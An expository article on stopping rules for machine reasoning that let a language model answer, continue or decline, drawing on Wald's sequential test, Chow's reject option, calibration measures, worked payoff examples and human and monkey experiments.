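# Stopping rules for machine reasoning that include the choice to decline

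## What it means to stop, answer or decline

A stopping rule for machine reasoning determines when a language model stops working on a question and what it does at that point. Language models are programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many of them now write a chain of thought, a working text that comes before the final answer, and a longer chain takes more computation. Most systems let the chain end only with an answer. A stopping rule can also let the model decline, which means ending the work without a definite answer by saying "I don't know", asking for missing information, or passing the question on. The theory behind such rules comes from wartime statistics and from research in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters.

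Suppose a user asks how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are the sum of two squares. After a page of working, the model has reached a candidate answer by counting the small cases and extrapolating. It can give that number now, which saves time if the number is right but leaves the user with a false figure that looks just like a true one if it is wrong. It can instead keep working and check the thousand cases one by one. That takes more tokens and time, and a slip partway through could spoil a total that was right before. Or it can decline, which leaves the user without a number. This is less useful than a right answer but usually better than a wrong one. The model could also decline by asking the user whether zero counts as a square. The question doesn't specify this, and it changes the total because some numbers, such as 16, are the sum of two squares only if zero is allowed.

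The designer has to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer, computation and an admission of ignorance, and the best rule follows from those penalties. It helps to identify the available choices before setting the penalties, because two quite different things are called a third option in the classical theory.

### Wald's test

During the Second World War, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis were analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. A decision problem they met there led the statistician Abraham Wald to formulate sequential analysis (Coleman, *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*). Wald let the observations determine when to stop, whereas a classical test fixes their number in advance. He published what statisticians now call the sequential probability ratio test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), and a book followed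 in 1947. According to the summary of Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), the most common application was deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of manufactured articles.

An inspector has a crate of parts that all came from one of two machines. Parts from the sound machine pass inspection 90% of the time, and parts from the worn machine pass 20%. The example is invented, but the two rates come from *Reliability of Sequential Hypothesis Testing Can Be Achieved by an Almost-Fixed-Length Test* (Lalitha and Javidi, 2016). The inspector tests one part at a time and keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the machine is sound divided by their probability if it is worn. Each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

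Before starting, the inspector sets two tolerable error rates: α, the chance of calling a worn machine sound, and β, the chance of calling a sound machine worn. These give two thresholds for the likelihood ratio. The inspector accepts "sound" if the ratio is at or above (1 − β)/α, accepts "worn" if it is at or below β/(1 − α), and otherwise tests another part. With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are 19 and about 0.053.

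| Part | Result | Likelihood ratio | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | pass | 4.5 | continue |
| 2 | fail | 0.56 | continue |
| 3 | pass | 2.5 | continue |
| 4 | pass | 11.4 | continue |
| 5 | pass | 51.3 | stop, accept "sound" |

The thresholds are approximate because the ratio moves in jumps and can overshoot them, as it does here on the fifth part. Each threshold also corresponds to a level of confidence. If the two machines were equally likely at first, a ratio of 19 means a 95% probability that the machine is sound.

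By stopping early, the sequential test needs on average no more than 17/30 of the observations that the best fixed-size test needs, for error rates of 3% or less. This figure comes from the article *Sequential analysis* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, which compares the two tests in a continuous-time version of the problem. Wald also proved that no test with error rates as low has a smaller expected number of observations, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the tester knows exactly what each hypothesis predicts.

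### The third outcome

Wald's test has two outcomes, accept and reject, and every run that ends does so in favour of one hypothesis or the other. Between the thresholds, the inspector has not reached a verdict and picks up another part, so "continue" is a step within the test rather than a third outcome.

Some later sequential tests can end by rejecting the null hypothesis (the default claim under test) but never by accepting it. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines a test that outputs 0 as long as there is too little evidence to reject the null and 1 once there is enough. An output of 0 gives the test's current status and does not end it.

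The option to stop without an answer has a separate origin in C. K. Chow's research on pattern recognition. Chow introduced a reject option in 1957, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived a general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection. Chow's recogniser cannot gather more evidence. Given the image of one character, for example, it can only name the character or reject the image. The optimal rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) restates, is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely label is below one minus the penalty for rejecting, where an error has a penalty of 1. If the penalty for rejecting is 0.2, the recogniser names the character only when that probability is at least 0.8.

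The penalty for declining also determines whether the option is worth having. With two labels and a penalty of 1 for either error, the better guess is wrong at most half the time, so declining has no advantage if its penalty is 0.5 or more. *Differentially Private Tests of Fisher's Sharp Null Hypothesis for Binary Outcomes* (2025) gives the general condition for two errors with different penalties: declining has no advantage once its penalty reaches half the harmonic mean of the two. If one error has a penalty of 1 and the other a penalty of 4, the limit is 0.8, and a system with a higher penalty for declining will always answer.

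Two of the tests that Lalitha and Javidi compare check the same average log-likelihood ratio against two thresholds. When the average falls between the thresholds, one test takes extra samples and the other rejects both hypotheses. They prove that, for large samples, the option to collect more data on rare occasions improves error rates as much as the option to give no verdict equally rarely. The difference still matters to whoever asked the question, because only the first test eventually gives a verdict in these cases, and it needs extra samples to do so.

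Statisticians have since built tests that may stop with no decision. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (Wang and Boukai, 2025) applies a design that Berger, Boukai and Wang proposed in 1997. The design uses the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the two hypotheses' likelihoods, each averaged over the parameter values that hypothesis allows. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the Bayes factor is below one cut-off, accepts it if the factor is above a higher one, and makes no decision in between.

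How often such a procedure ends without a verdict depends on the stopping rule as well as the evidence. Kazin (2026) shows this in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* by simulating flips of a fair coin and testing whether the chance of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55. One rule stops when the 95% interval for that chance is 0.08 wide, and only then checks whether the interval lies inside the band, outside it or across an edge. It is inconclusive in 62% of runs. Kazin's own rule keeps flipping until the interval is both narrow enough and clear of the edges. It is inconclusive in only 2% of runs and takes a median of 5% more flips. A third rule stops as soon as the interval clears an edge, whatever its width. It also nearly always reaches a verdict, but in about 6% of runs it calls the fair coin unfair, an error that Kazin's rule avoids.

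Existing decision theory already covers the choice to decline. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949) and Wald's general decision theory (1950) treat stopping as a problem of costs and payoffs, with whatever final actions the situation offers. In *Optimal Sequential Procedures with Bayes Decision Rules*, Novikov (2008) defines a procedure as a stopping rule, which gives the probability of stopping after each observation, and a decision rule, which picks an action from a decision space once the procedure has stopped. The aim is to minimise the cost of observing plus the expected loss from the final action. The decision space isn't limited to "accept" and "reject", so it can also include "decline", with its own loss, and the same mathematics applies.

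A good rule may decline only at certain stages, even if declining is always allowed. Epstein and Ji (2019), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, study a person who can bet on red or blue from an urn of unknown composition, or take an outside option, a bet at even odds. The person can first pay to observe a noisy signal. If the person knows that the urn favours one colour, and by how much, but not which colour it is, the person either takes the outside option immediately or keeps observing until the signals favour one colour strongly enough to bet on it. Observing for a while and then taking the outside option is never optimal, because mixed signals return the person to the starting position, where observing was worth paying for. Epstein and Ji conjecture that this would change if the urn might also be evenly split, because mixed signals would then suggest that there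 is little to find. Similarly, a model working on a problem should have most reason to decline partway through when its work so far has shown that the question is harder than it looked, or when its budget is about to run out.

### From samples to tokens

The parts of the classical picture have rough counterparts in a language model. The stream of observations becomes the chain of thought, and the cost per observation becomes the cost per token. A checkpoint is a point in the reasoning where the rule determines whether the model answers, declines or continues. The reasoning budget is the limit on the tokens, samples or time the model may use on one question. Such computation, done after training, is called test-time compute.

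*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) divides the chain into chunks. After each chunk, the model has a running answer and a number that summarises its progress, such as its confidence or how stable the answer has been. The policy picks a stopping time within the budget, then either commits to the running answer or abstains and passes the question to a fallback. Other systems decide whether to abstain by screening the question before reasoning starts or by judging the finished response. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) argues for deciding during the reasoning, because the question alone often gives little information about which path the model will take or where it might fail.

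By default, a reasoning model stops reasoning when it generates a special end-of-thinking marker, and then it writes its answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, a simple way to override this. The software can cut the reasoning short by inserting the marker itself, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". It can also prolong the reasoning by suppressing the marker when the model generates one and appending "Wait", after which the model continues from its own text. In the paper's example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and generates the marker. The software appends "Wait" instead, and the model rereads the word and corrects its count to 3.

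Later papers test variations on budget forcing. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tests two versions. One appends "Wait" each time the model tries to stop, and the other keeps appending it until the reasoning reaches an exact number of tokens. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces the word with a token trained for the purpose. Whether the extra reasoning improves the answer is contested. Budget forcing can make the model continue or answer now, but it provides no option to decline. When the budget runs out, it extracts the model's current best answer, however poor. A stopping rule that includes declining has to add that option by some other method.

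A model can also use its budget to attempt a question several times. Muennighoff and colleagues distinguish sequential methods, in which later computation builds on earlier steps, from parallel ones, in which the model makes independent attempts and, for instance, takes a majority vote. Repeated sampling is much closer to what Wald's inspector does. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) compares a log-likelihood ratio, computed from how often the leading answer has come up, with thresholds that depend on the tolerated chance of error. But the hypothesis being tested is now about which answer the model tends to give. Twenty independent attempts are good evidence of that but weaker evidence of which answer is true, because a model with a firm misconception will keep giving the same wrong answer.

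The analogy fits even less well within a single chain of thought. The inspector learns a new fact from each part tested, but a model without a search engine or some other tool gets no outside facts as it reasons. The model generates each token from the tokens before it, so a mistake in the third line can become a premise in the fortieth, and restating a conclusion five times adds no support for it. More reasoning can still help because it lets the model calculate, and working through the sums of two squares does get it closer to the total.

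Novikov's framework allows observations to depend on one another, but it requires the tester to know how probable every sequence is under each state of the world. No known formula gives the probability that a language model would produce a particular page of reasoning if the answer it leads to were wrong. Wald's thresholds therefore lose their guarantees when applied to language models, and a practical rule has to estimate the chance of success from signals whose reliability someone must first check.

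### Calibration, coverage and selective accuracy

Evaluators check a confidence signal by comparing it with results. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Evaluators usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

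Suppose a model attempts 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 50% confidence, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.15, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. The model is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second. These errors cancel out in the averages, so its average confidence and overall accuracy are both 74%, and it would look perfectly calibrated if only those two figures were compared.

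Two further measures apply once the model may decline. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. If the model above answers everything, coverage is 100% and selective accuracy is 74%. If it declines whenever its confidence is 50%, coverage falls to 60% and selective accuracy rises to 80%. Neither measure is very informative alone, since a model that correctly answers one easy question and declines the other 99 has a selective accuracy of 100%. Evaluators therefore often plot errors against rejections over a range of thresholds.

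A poorly calibrated model can still raise its selective accuracy by declining the questions it is least confident about. Declining the low-confidence group raised accuracy here because the model ranked its answers in the right order, and the gain would have been the same if it had stated 99% and 98%. A fixed threshold, however, works as intended only if the stated confidences are accurate. An operator who wants answers only where the chance of being right is at least 85% would accept the first group, because its stated confidence is 90%, but only 80% of those answers would be correct.

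Declining needlessly is also a failure. In *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025) study a test that may abstain when an adversary has tampered with the data, but they count abstaining on clean data as an error, just like a wrong verdict.

### Declining and refusing

Models also refuse questions for reasons unrelated to what they know. A model may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent, and may be highly confident that its explanation would be correct, but refuse because a policy forbids the answer. A larger reasoning budget would not change that. Under a stopping rule, the choice to decline depends instead on the model's chance of being right and how much more reasoning it would take to improve that chance. An evaluator who counts refusals as declines will understate coverage and may wrongly conclude that the model is cautious about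 its own knowledge.

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a second model to sort replies, with a prompt that defines abstention broadly. "I don't know" and "I can't answer" count, and so do replies that express high uncertainty, make assumptions or point out a problem in the question. A reply that answers the question as written, without enough caveats, does not count. The definition therefore includes some replies that give a definite answer, such as one that states an assumption and then gives a number.

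A model can also lack knowledge in more than one way. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the right label is unclear, from novelty rejection, where the case is far from anything in the training data. If a question is ambiguous, the model can ask the user what they meant. The user who asked about sums of two squares, for example, can say in one word whether zero counts. If the question is about a field that its training data barely covers, the model would do better to refer the user to someone who knows that field.

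## Working out a stopping rule from costs and payoffs

A designer can calculate the best stopping rule after setting three values on a scale where a right answer scores 1. The error penalty, λ, is the amount deducted for a wrong answer. The value of declining, d, is what it is worth to the user when the model declines. The step penalty, c, is the amount deducted for each additional step of work.

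These values are judgments about how people will use the answers. With λ = 3, one wrong answer cancels out three right ones. With c = 0.02, a right answer is worth fifty steps of work. Declining is worth 0 if it leaves the user no better or worse off than before asking. Its value could be negative if it holds up other work, or positive if the model declines by asking a question that helps the user.

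### Answering or declining with no more work to do

Suppose the model has finished working and has an answer that is right with probability p. Answering earns 1 with probability p and costs λ with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Declining earns d. Answering is therefore at least as good as declining when

p ≥ (d + λ)/(1 + λ)

This is the answer threshold for a single decision. With λ = 3 and d = 0, it is 75%. By answering, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, and a model that is 70% sure loses 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 on average.

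| Error penalty | Threshold if d = −0.2 | Threshold if d = 0 | Threshold if d = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0 | always answer | always answer | 20% |
| λ = 1 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| λ = 3 | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| λ = 9 | 88% | 90% | 92% |

With λ = 0 and d = 0, declining can never score better than guessing, as on an exam that takes no marks off for wrong answers. The table also shows that d matters less as the penalty for errors grows. Raising d from 0 to 0.2 moves the threshold by ten percentage points when λ = 1 but by only two when λ = 9. A designer who is unsure how much declining is worth can therefore worry less about it when the penalty for errors is large.

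Chow's reject rule is the same rule, rescaled so that the penalty is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The penalty for rejecting is then (1 − d)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3 and d = 0, this is 0.25, so the rule again requires 75% confidence to answer.

### Adding the option to continue

A model that can still do more work has to compare answering and declining with a third option, whose payoff depends on what the model will do later. Let s stand for everything relevant at a checkpoint, including the results so far and the budget left. The value of being in that state is

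V(s) = max { (1 + λ)p(s) − λ, d, E[V(s′)] − c }

The first term is the payoff from answering, where p(s) is the chance that the leading answer is right. The second is the payoff from declining. In the third, s′ is the state after one more step, and E[V(s′)] is the average value of that state over the step's possible results. At the last checkpoint the third term drops out, so the value is the larger of the first two. The designer starts there and uses the values at each checkpoint to calculate those at the one before.

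Novikov derives a general form of this recursion that minimises losses instead of maximising payoffs. At each stage, the designer finds the best final action, then compares it with continuing. Novikov notes that the designer must also consider stopping before the first observation, because even the best procedure that takes at least one observation can be worse than deciding immediately.

The formula does not include the cost of earlier steps, because that money is gone whichever option the model takes. Having spent most of its budget on a question is therefore no reason for the model to answer it.

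Because the model can always decline, it should never answer with less confidence than the one-shot threshold. It may need more, since continuing can be better than answering even above 75%. A model with little confidence should still keep working if the next few steps are likely to settle the question, so the decline threshold applies to the expected payoff from continuing. The model should decline when that payoff, net of its cost, and the payoff from answering are both below d. Some rules for halting a language model's chain of thought also use an estimate of the payoff from continuing.

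### When the quality of the evidence is known

The recursion has a simple solution when there are two possible answers, A and B, and each check points to the true one with the same known probability. The model only needs to track p, which is now the probability that A is true. We assume for now that there is no limit on the number of checks.

Any fixed plan, such as "check until one answer is three ahead", has one expected payoff if A is true and another if B is true. Its overall payoff is the average of the two, weighted by p and 1 − p, so its graph against p is a straight line. The best plan at each p is the one whose line is highest there. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, minimise costs instead, so they take the lower edge of the lines, which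 is concave.

The curve never falls below d, because the model can always decline. Declining is optimal wherever the curve equals d. Since d is the lowest value the curve can take and the curve is convex, this happens on at most one interval of p. As p rises from 0 to 1, the best action changes from answering B to continuing, then declining, then continuing again, and finally answering A, although some of these regions may be missing.

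If the payoffs treat A and B alike, the curve is symmetric, so any interval in which the model declines must be centred on 50%. A model that starts at 50:50 therefore declines at once if there is such an interval and never declines if there isn't. Epstein and Ji prove a similar result for a signal that arrives continuously.

For example, let λ = 3 and d = 0, and suppose each check favors the correct answer 60% of the time. If each check reduces the payoff by 0.02, a model that starts at 50:50 should keep checking until one answer is six checks ahead, when it will be 91.9% sure. This takes about 25 checks on average and has an expected payoff of 0.174, and the model never declines. If each check reduces the payoff by 0.03, no plan that starts from 50:50 has an expected payoff above 0, so the model should decline without checking.

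A model that starts out favoring one answer can decline partway through. Suppose checks cost 0.03 and the model is 60% sure of A. It should continue until its confidence in A either rises to 88.4%, at which point it answers, or falls to 50%, at which point it declines. This plan is worth only 0.019, but the same model starting from 50:50 would gain nothing by working.

A limit on the number of checks can also lead a model to decline midway, because continuing is worth less as the budget runs out. If each check is right 80% of the time and subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, the expected payoff at 50:50 is 0.48 with two checks left, 0.18 with one left and 0 with none left. With a budget of four checks, a model starting at 50:50 should begin work but decline if the checks split evenly. The remaining reason to decline midway is that the question's difficulty is uncertain, and the checks provide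 evidence about it.

### A four-check example

Suppose a model faces a stream of questions, each with two answers that are equally likely at first. Half the questions are tractable, meaning that each check points to the true answer with probability 0.8. On the other half, a check is no better than a coin flip. The model can't tell the two kinds apart in advance. The parameters are λ = 3, d = 0 and c = 0.02. The model can make at most four checks per question. The checks on any given question are independent, though steps in a single chain of thought usually are not.

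Two checks agree when both are right or both are wrong. On a tractable question, both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. On an intractable one, each of these outcomes has probability 0.25. Averaged over the two kinds of question, both checks are right 44.5% of the time and both are wrong 14.5% of the time. They therefore agree on 59% of questions, and when they agree, their answer is right 0.445/0.59 = 75.4% of the time.

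The same method gives the confidence for every other combination of results. Working backwards from the fourth check then gives the values in the table, where 2–1 means two checks favour the leading answer and one favours the other.

| Checks so far | Confidence in the leading answer | Payoff from answering | Payoff from continuing | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 50.0% | −1.000 | +0.080 | continue |
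| 1–0 | 65.0% | −0.400 | +0.100 | continue |
| 1–1 | 50.0% | −1.000 | −0.020 | decline |
| 2–0 | 75.4% | +0.017 | +0.204 | continue |
| 2–1 | 61.7% | −0.532 | −0.020 | decline |
| 3–0 | 82.7% | +0.309 | +0.343 | continue |
| 3–1 | 70.5% | −0.179 | no checks left | decline |
| 4–0 | 88.0% | +0.522 | no checks left | answer |

At 3–0, for instance, answering is worth 4 × 0.827 − 3 = 0.309. If the model continues, the fourth check agrees with the first three 69.6% of the time, and answering is then worth 0.522. Otherwise the model declines and gets 0. Continuing is therefore worth 0.696 × 0.522 − 0.02 = 0.343, slightly more than the 0.309 from answering now.

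The best rule is to decline at the first disagreement and to answer only after four checks agree. Under this rule, the model answers 26.8% of the questions and gets 88.0% of those right. A direct count confirms the rule's value of +0.080 per question. The model is right on 23.6% of all questions and wrong on 3.2%, so the average payoff before the cost of checking is 0.236 − 3 × 0.032 = 0.140. It makes two checks on every question, a third on 59% and a fourth on 38.5%, which averages 2.975 checks at a total cost of 0.060. Subtracting that cost from 0.140 leaves +0.080.

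The table also shows why confidence alone can't determine when to decline. The model continues at 65.0% confidence after one check (1–0) because it has three checks left and might still reach 88%. It declines at 70.5% after four checks (3–1) because it has no checks left and needs 75% to answer.

The model declines at the first disagreement because a split lowers the probability that the question is tractable from 50% to 39%, and the best result it can still reach from 1–1 is 3–1, which is not enough to answer. This decision depends on both the unknown difficulty and the limit of four checks. If the question were known to be tractable, the last two checks would be worth 0.48 after a split, as in the earlier example. If the limit were six checks instead of four, continuing after the split would be worth 0.023 even with the difficulty unknown.

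Even with no limit, the model would eventually decline if its checks kept splitting evenly. Each evenly split pair multiplies the odds that the question is tractable by 0.64, so five such pairs reduce the chance that it is tractable to about 10%. Epstein and Ji conjectured this pattern for an urn that might be evenly split.

The rule is quite cautious. It answers 41% of the tractable questions and 12.5% of the others. If fewer than about 35% of the questions were tractable, even this rule would lose on average, and the model should decline everything at the start.

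### If an answer is compulsory

If the model has to answer every question and everything else stays the same, the best rule is to make two checks and answer if they agree, with 75.4% confidence. If they disagree, the model makes a third check and gives the answer that check supports, with 61.7% confidence. Under this rule, the model makes 2.41 checks on average and is right on 69.8% of the questions, and the rule is worth −0.256 per question.

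This rule does less work on the promising questions than the rule that can decline. At 2–0 it answers immediately, while the other rule goes on to a third and a fourth check. A check is worth paying for only if it could change what the model does, and when the model must answer, neither of these checks could. If the third check disagrees, confidence falls to 61.7%, but the same answer is still ahead, so the model would give it anyway. If the fourth disagrees as well, the result is a 2–2 tie, which gives the model no reason to switch.

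When the model can decline, the same third check is valuable because, if it disagrees, the model can decline and get 0 instead of answering at an expected loss of 0.532. This raises the value of being at 2–0 from 0.017 to 0.204.

A designer might build the compulsory rule first and then add the option to decline. The model would stop at the same points as before, but decline whenever its confidence was below 75%.

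| Rule | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Average checks | Payoff per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best rule with declining | 26.8% | 88.0% | 2.98 | +0.080 |
| Best rule if an answer is compulsory | 100% | 69.8% | 2.41 | −0.256 |
| Compulsory rule with declining added | 59.0% | 75.4% | 2.41 | −0.038 |
| Decline everything at the start | 0% | none answered | 0 | 0 |

Adding the option to decline avoids most of the loss, but the result is still worse than declining every question without doing any work. The amended rule falls short of the best rule by 0.118 per question. Making a third check after a split, then declining regardless of the result, accounts for 0.008 of this. The other 0.110 comes from answering promising questions too early, at 75.4% confidence, where the payoff is barely above zero.

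The rules for when to answer and when to decline therefore have to be designed together. Adding a confidence filter to a system tuned to answer everything leaves its stopping points unchanged, and those were chosen on the assumption that it would always answer. In this example, the option to decline is useful mainly because it makes longer work on the promising questions worthwhile. The size of the effect depends on the invented numbers, but the effect can arise whenever further work might lead a model to withhold an answer it would otherwise give.

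### Why the answer threshold can fall with time

Under the compulsory rule, the model may answer when it is less sure than it was when it chose to continue. After one check it is 65.0% sure and continues, but after a split and a third check it is only 61.7% sure and answers. This is rational because by then another check could not improve its answer.

Frazier and Yu prove a more general result about deadlines. They add a deadline, whose timing may be uncertain, to the problem that Wald's test solves. The penalty is 1 for an error, c for each observation, and at least 0.5 for missing the deadline. They assume that, until the deadline arrives, the chance that it will arrive soon never decreases. The best policy is then to stop as soon as the belief reaches either of two thresholds, which move towards 50% over time and eventually meet.

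The proof works backwards, as in the four-check example. At the last moment before a fixed deadline, a guess is wrong at most half the time, so guessing is no worse than being late, and the model should answer whatever its confidence. One step earlier, another observation is worth making only if the belief is close to 50%, where it could change the choice. With more time left, the model should continue over a wider range of beliefs. When the deadline is uncertain, the thresholds start to fall earlier because the risk of missing it is spread over more of the trial.

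Frazier and Yu's guarantee of falling thresholds depends on the assumed penalty for lateness. They note that if the penalty for missing the deadline is less than 0.5, someone with a belief near 50% may prefer to run out of time rather than guess, and the range of beliefs for continuing may then widen as the deadline approaches. Running out of time is in effect a way to decline, so the guarantee holds only where there is no low-penalty way to avoid answering.

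Unknown difficulty can lower the threshold even without a deadline. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) studies a person choosing between two goods who receives noisy signals of each one's value, at a constant cost per unit of time. If the person knows how far apart the values are but not which good is better, the best threshold is constant, because balanced signals return the person to the start, as with Epstein and Ji's urn. If the difference is also unknown, balanced signals are evidence that the goods are worth nearly the same, so the person should stop and pick one.

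An earlier version of the work, *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015), gives an approximate formula for this threshold. Let σ₀² be the variance of the person's initial uncertainty about each value, and let α be the noisiness of the signals. The person should stop at time t when the estimated difference in value reaches about

1 / [2cα²(1/σ₀² + t/α²)²]

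With c = 0.05 and σ₀ = α = 1, this comes to 10/(1 + t)², so the required difference is about 0.4 at time 4 and 0.1 at time 9.

As a result, slow decisions are less accurate on average than quick ones, even though the person has more information by the time they make them. Clear signals end the process early, and easy problems are more likely to produce clear signals, so late decisions are mostly about hard problems. Fudenberg and colleagues show that these selection effects always outweigh the benefit of the extra information if the person's initial beliefs are correct. So if a model's longest attempts are its least accurate, a designer can't conclude from this alone that the extra work did harm.

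The result about goods carries over only partly to questions with right and wrong answers. Someone who picks the slightly worse of two nearly equal goods loses very little, but a model that can't tell a true answer from a false one incurs the full error penalty if it picks the false one. As with goods, more work on a hard question may have little value. The model should then answer with low confidence if an answer is compulsory, but if it is allowed to decline, it should often do that instead.

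When declining is an option, the answer threshold can still fall as the budget runs out, but not below (d + λ)/(1 + λ). In the four-check example, 82.7% confidence is not enough to answer at the third check, because continuing is better. At the fourth check, 75% or more would be enough.

A falling threshold also isn't good evidence that someone is stopping optimally. Fudenberg and colleagues also let the cost of time vary, and prove that any finite path of thresholds is optimal under some cost schedule, at least if the person can stop only at a finite set of times. An evaluator needs to know the costs before judging whether a threshold falls too fast.

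### How people and monkeys stop

People accept lower confidence as they work longer. Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, calls this the diminishing criterion model. According to the model, people's confidence tends to rise while they work on a problem, but the level they consider good enough falls. They therefore spend longer on hard problems than on easy ones and finish with less confidence.

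In one experiment, 44 students looked for a word that forms a compound or phrase with each of three others, as "apple" does with "pine", "crab" and "sauce". They rated their confidence about every 15 seconds, and half of them could also respond "don't know". Early in their work on one group of problems, the students with this option averaged 33% confidence and kept working. They had the same average confidence in their slowest solutions when they submitted them. They used "don't know" mostly after long effort, at 57 seconds on average. Submitting an answer at 33% confidence was not necessarily a mistake, because the experiment set no explicit penalty for errors, and any answer is worth giving when λ = 0 and d = 0.

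In *It's Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman (2026) adds a separate criterion for declining and tests it in three experiments with 596 people. In most conditions, a right answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2 and declining scored 0. These payoffs correspond to λ = 1 and d = 0, so the one-shot threshold is 50%. In one group that solved verbal analogies, average confidence was above that threshold for submitted answers (81%) and below it for declined ones (39%). Confidence in submitted answers fell as people took longer. Confidence in declined answers showed no trend with time in any group, which makes sense if people compare a poor answer with a fixed payoff for declining.

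People responded less well to a change in the payoffs. In one group, 63 people each started with a bonus of 60 pence, lost 4 pence for each wrong answer and gained nothing for right ones. They could have kept the full bonus by declining every question, but only one person did. The group declined 23% of the questions, compared with 12% under the balanced payoffs.

People were also slow to give up on the analogies. The group with average confidences of 81% and 39% spent 17.3 seconds on questions they declined and 11.9 seconds on those they answered. Under the best rule in the four-check example, declining instead comes sooner, after 2.6 checks on average, and answering comes only after four. On general knowledge questions, people with a "don't know" option took less time to decline (16.8 seconds) than to answer (20.1 seconds). In all three experiments, participants had to choose an answer and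 rate their confidence before they could decline, so these times may differ from those of people who can move on without doing so.

Monkeys can also use an option to decline. In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) trained two monkeys to report which way a cloud of flickering dots was moving. They varied the viewing time and the share of dots that moved together. On a random half of trials, they offered a third target after the dots had disappeared, and choosing it guaranteed about 80% of the reward for a correct report. A wrong report earned nothing and led to a short time-out. If we ignore the time-out, λ is 0 and d is 0.8, so a monkey should report a direction only when it is at least 80% sure.

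The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, their reports were more accurate than on trials where it was not available, at almost every level of difficulty. The difficulty of the display alone can't explain a gain among trials of the same difficulty, so the monkeys must also have been using how certain they were on each trial. A later experiment with two monkeys, *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, found the same pattern. Neither result is about when to stop working, because the experimenters controlled the viewing time and the monkeys didn't know while watching whether the sure reward would be available.

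Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from 70 neurons in a part of the parietal cortex where firing rates track the evidence for each direction. The monkey was more likely to take the sure reward when firing rates were intermediate, which indicates that neither direction had much of a lead. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) used a version of the task in which the monkeys chose when to respond. Shortly before the response, neurons in the same area carried information about whether the choice was correct.

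To explain the monkeys' choices, Kiani and Shadlen use a model in which confidence depends on both the accumulated evidence and the time taken to accumulate it. The same is true in the four-check example, where a lead of two checks gives 75.4% confidence after two checks but only 70.5% after four, because the one check that disagreed makes it more likely that the question is intractable. If the question were known to be tractable, the same lead would give 94.1% confidence in both cases.

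## Estimating the chance of success while a model reasons

In the four-check example, the model could calculate its exact confidence at every checkpoint. A real system has to estimate two probabilities. The chance that its current answer is right determines whether answering is worthwhile, and the chance that it will end with a right answer after more work matters when deciding whether to decline.

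### Right now and right in the end

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compare two chains that each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. The first chain's current answer has a 75% chance of being right, so stopping now raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. The second chain's current answer has a 25% chance, so stopping now lowers the chance of success by 25 points. Even a perfect forecast of the final result would be 50% for both chains, so it can't show which one to stop.

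They also created cases where the present answer is probably wrong but the final one is probably right. They took 90 points at which a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, already had the right answer to a maths problem, and inserted into its reasoning a sentence that announced an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when made to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue. With λ = 3 and d = 0, answering immediately is worth −1.71 on average and answering at the end is worth +0.74, before the cost of the extra tokens. A rule based only on the present answer would decline and miss that gain.

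Losing a right answer is less common. Fresh continuations from 379 points where the model had the right answer, with no misleading sentence inserted, ended in a wrong answer about 3.6% of the time. A few problems accounted for most of these losses.

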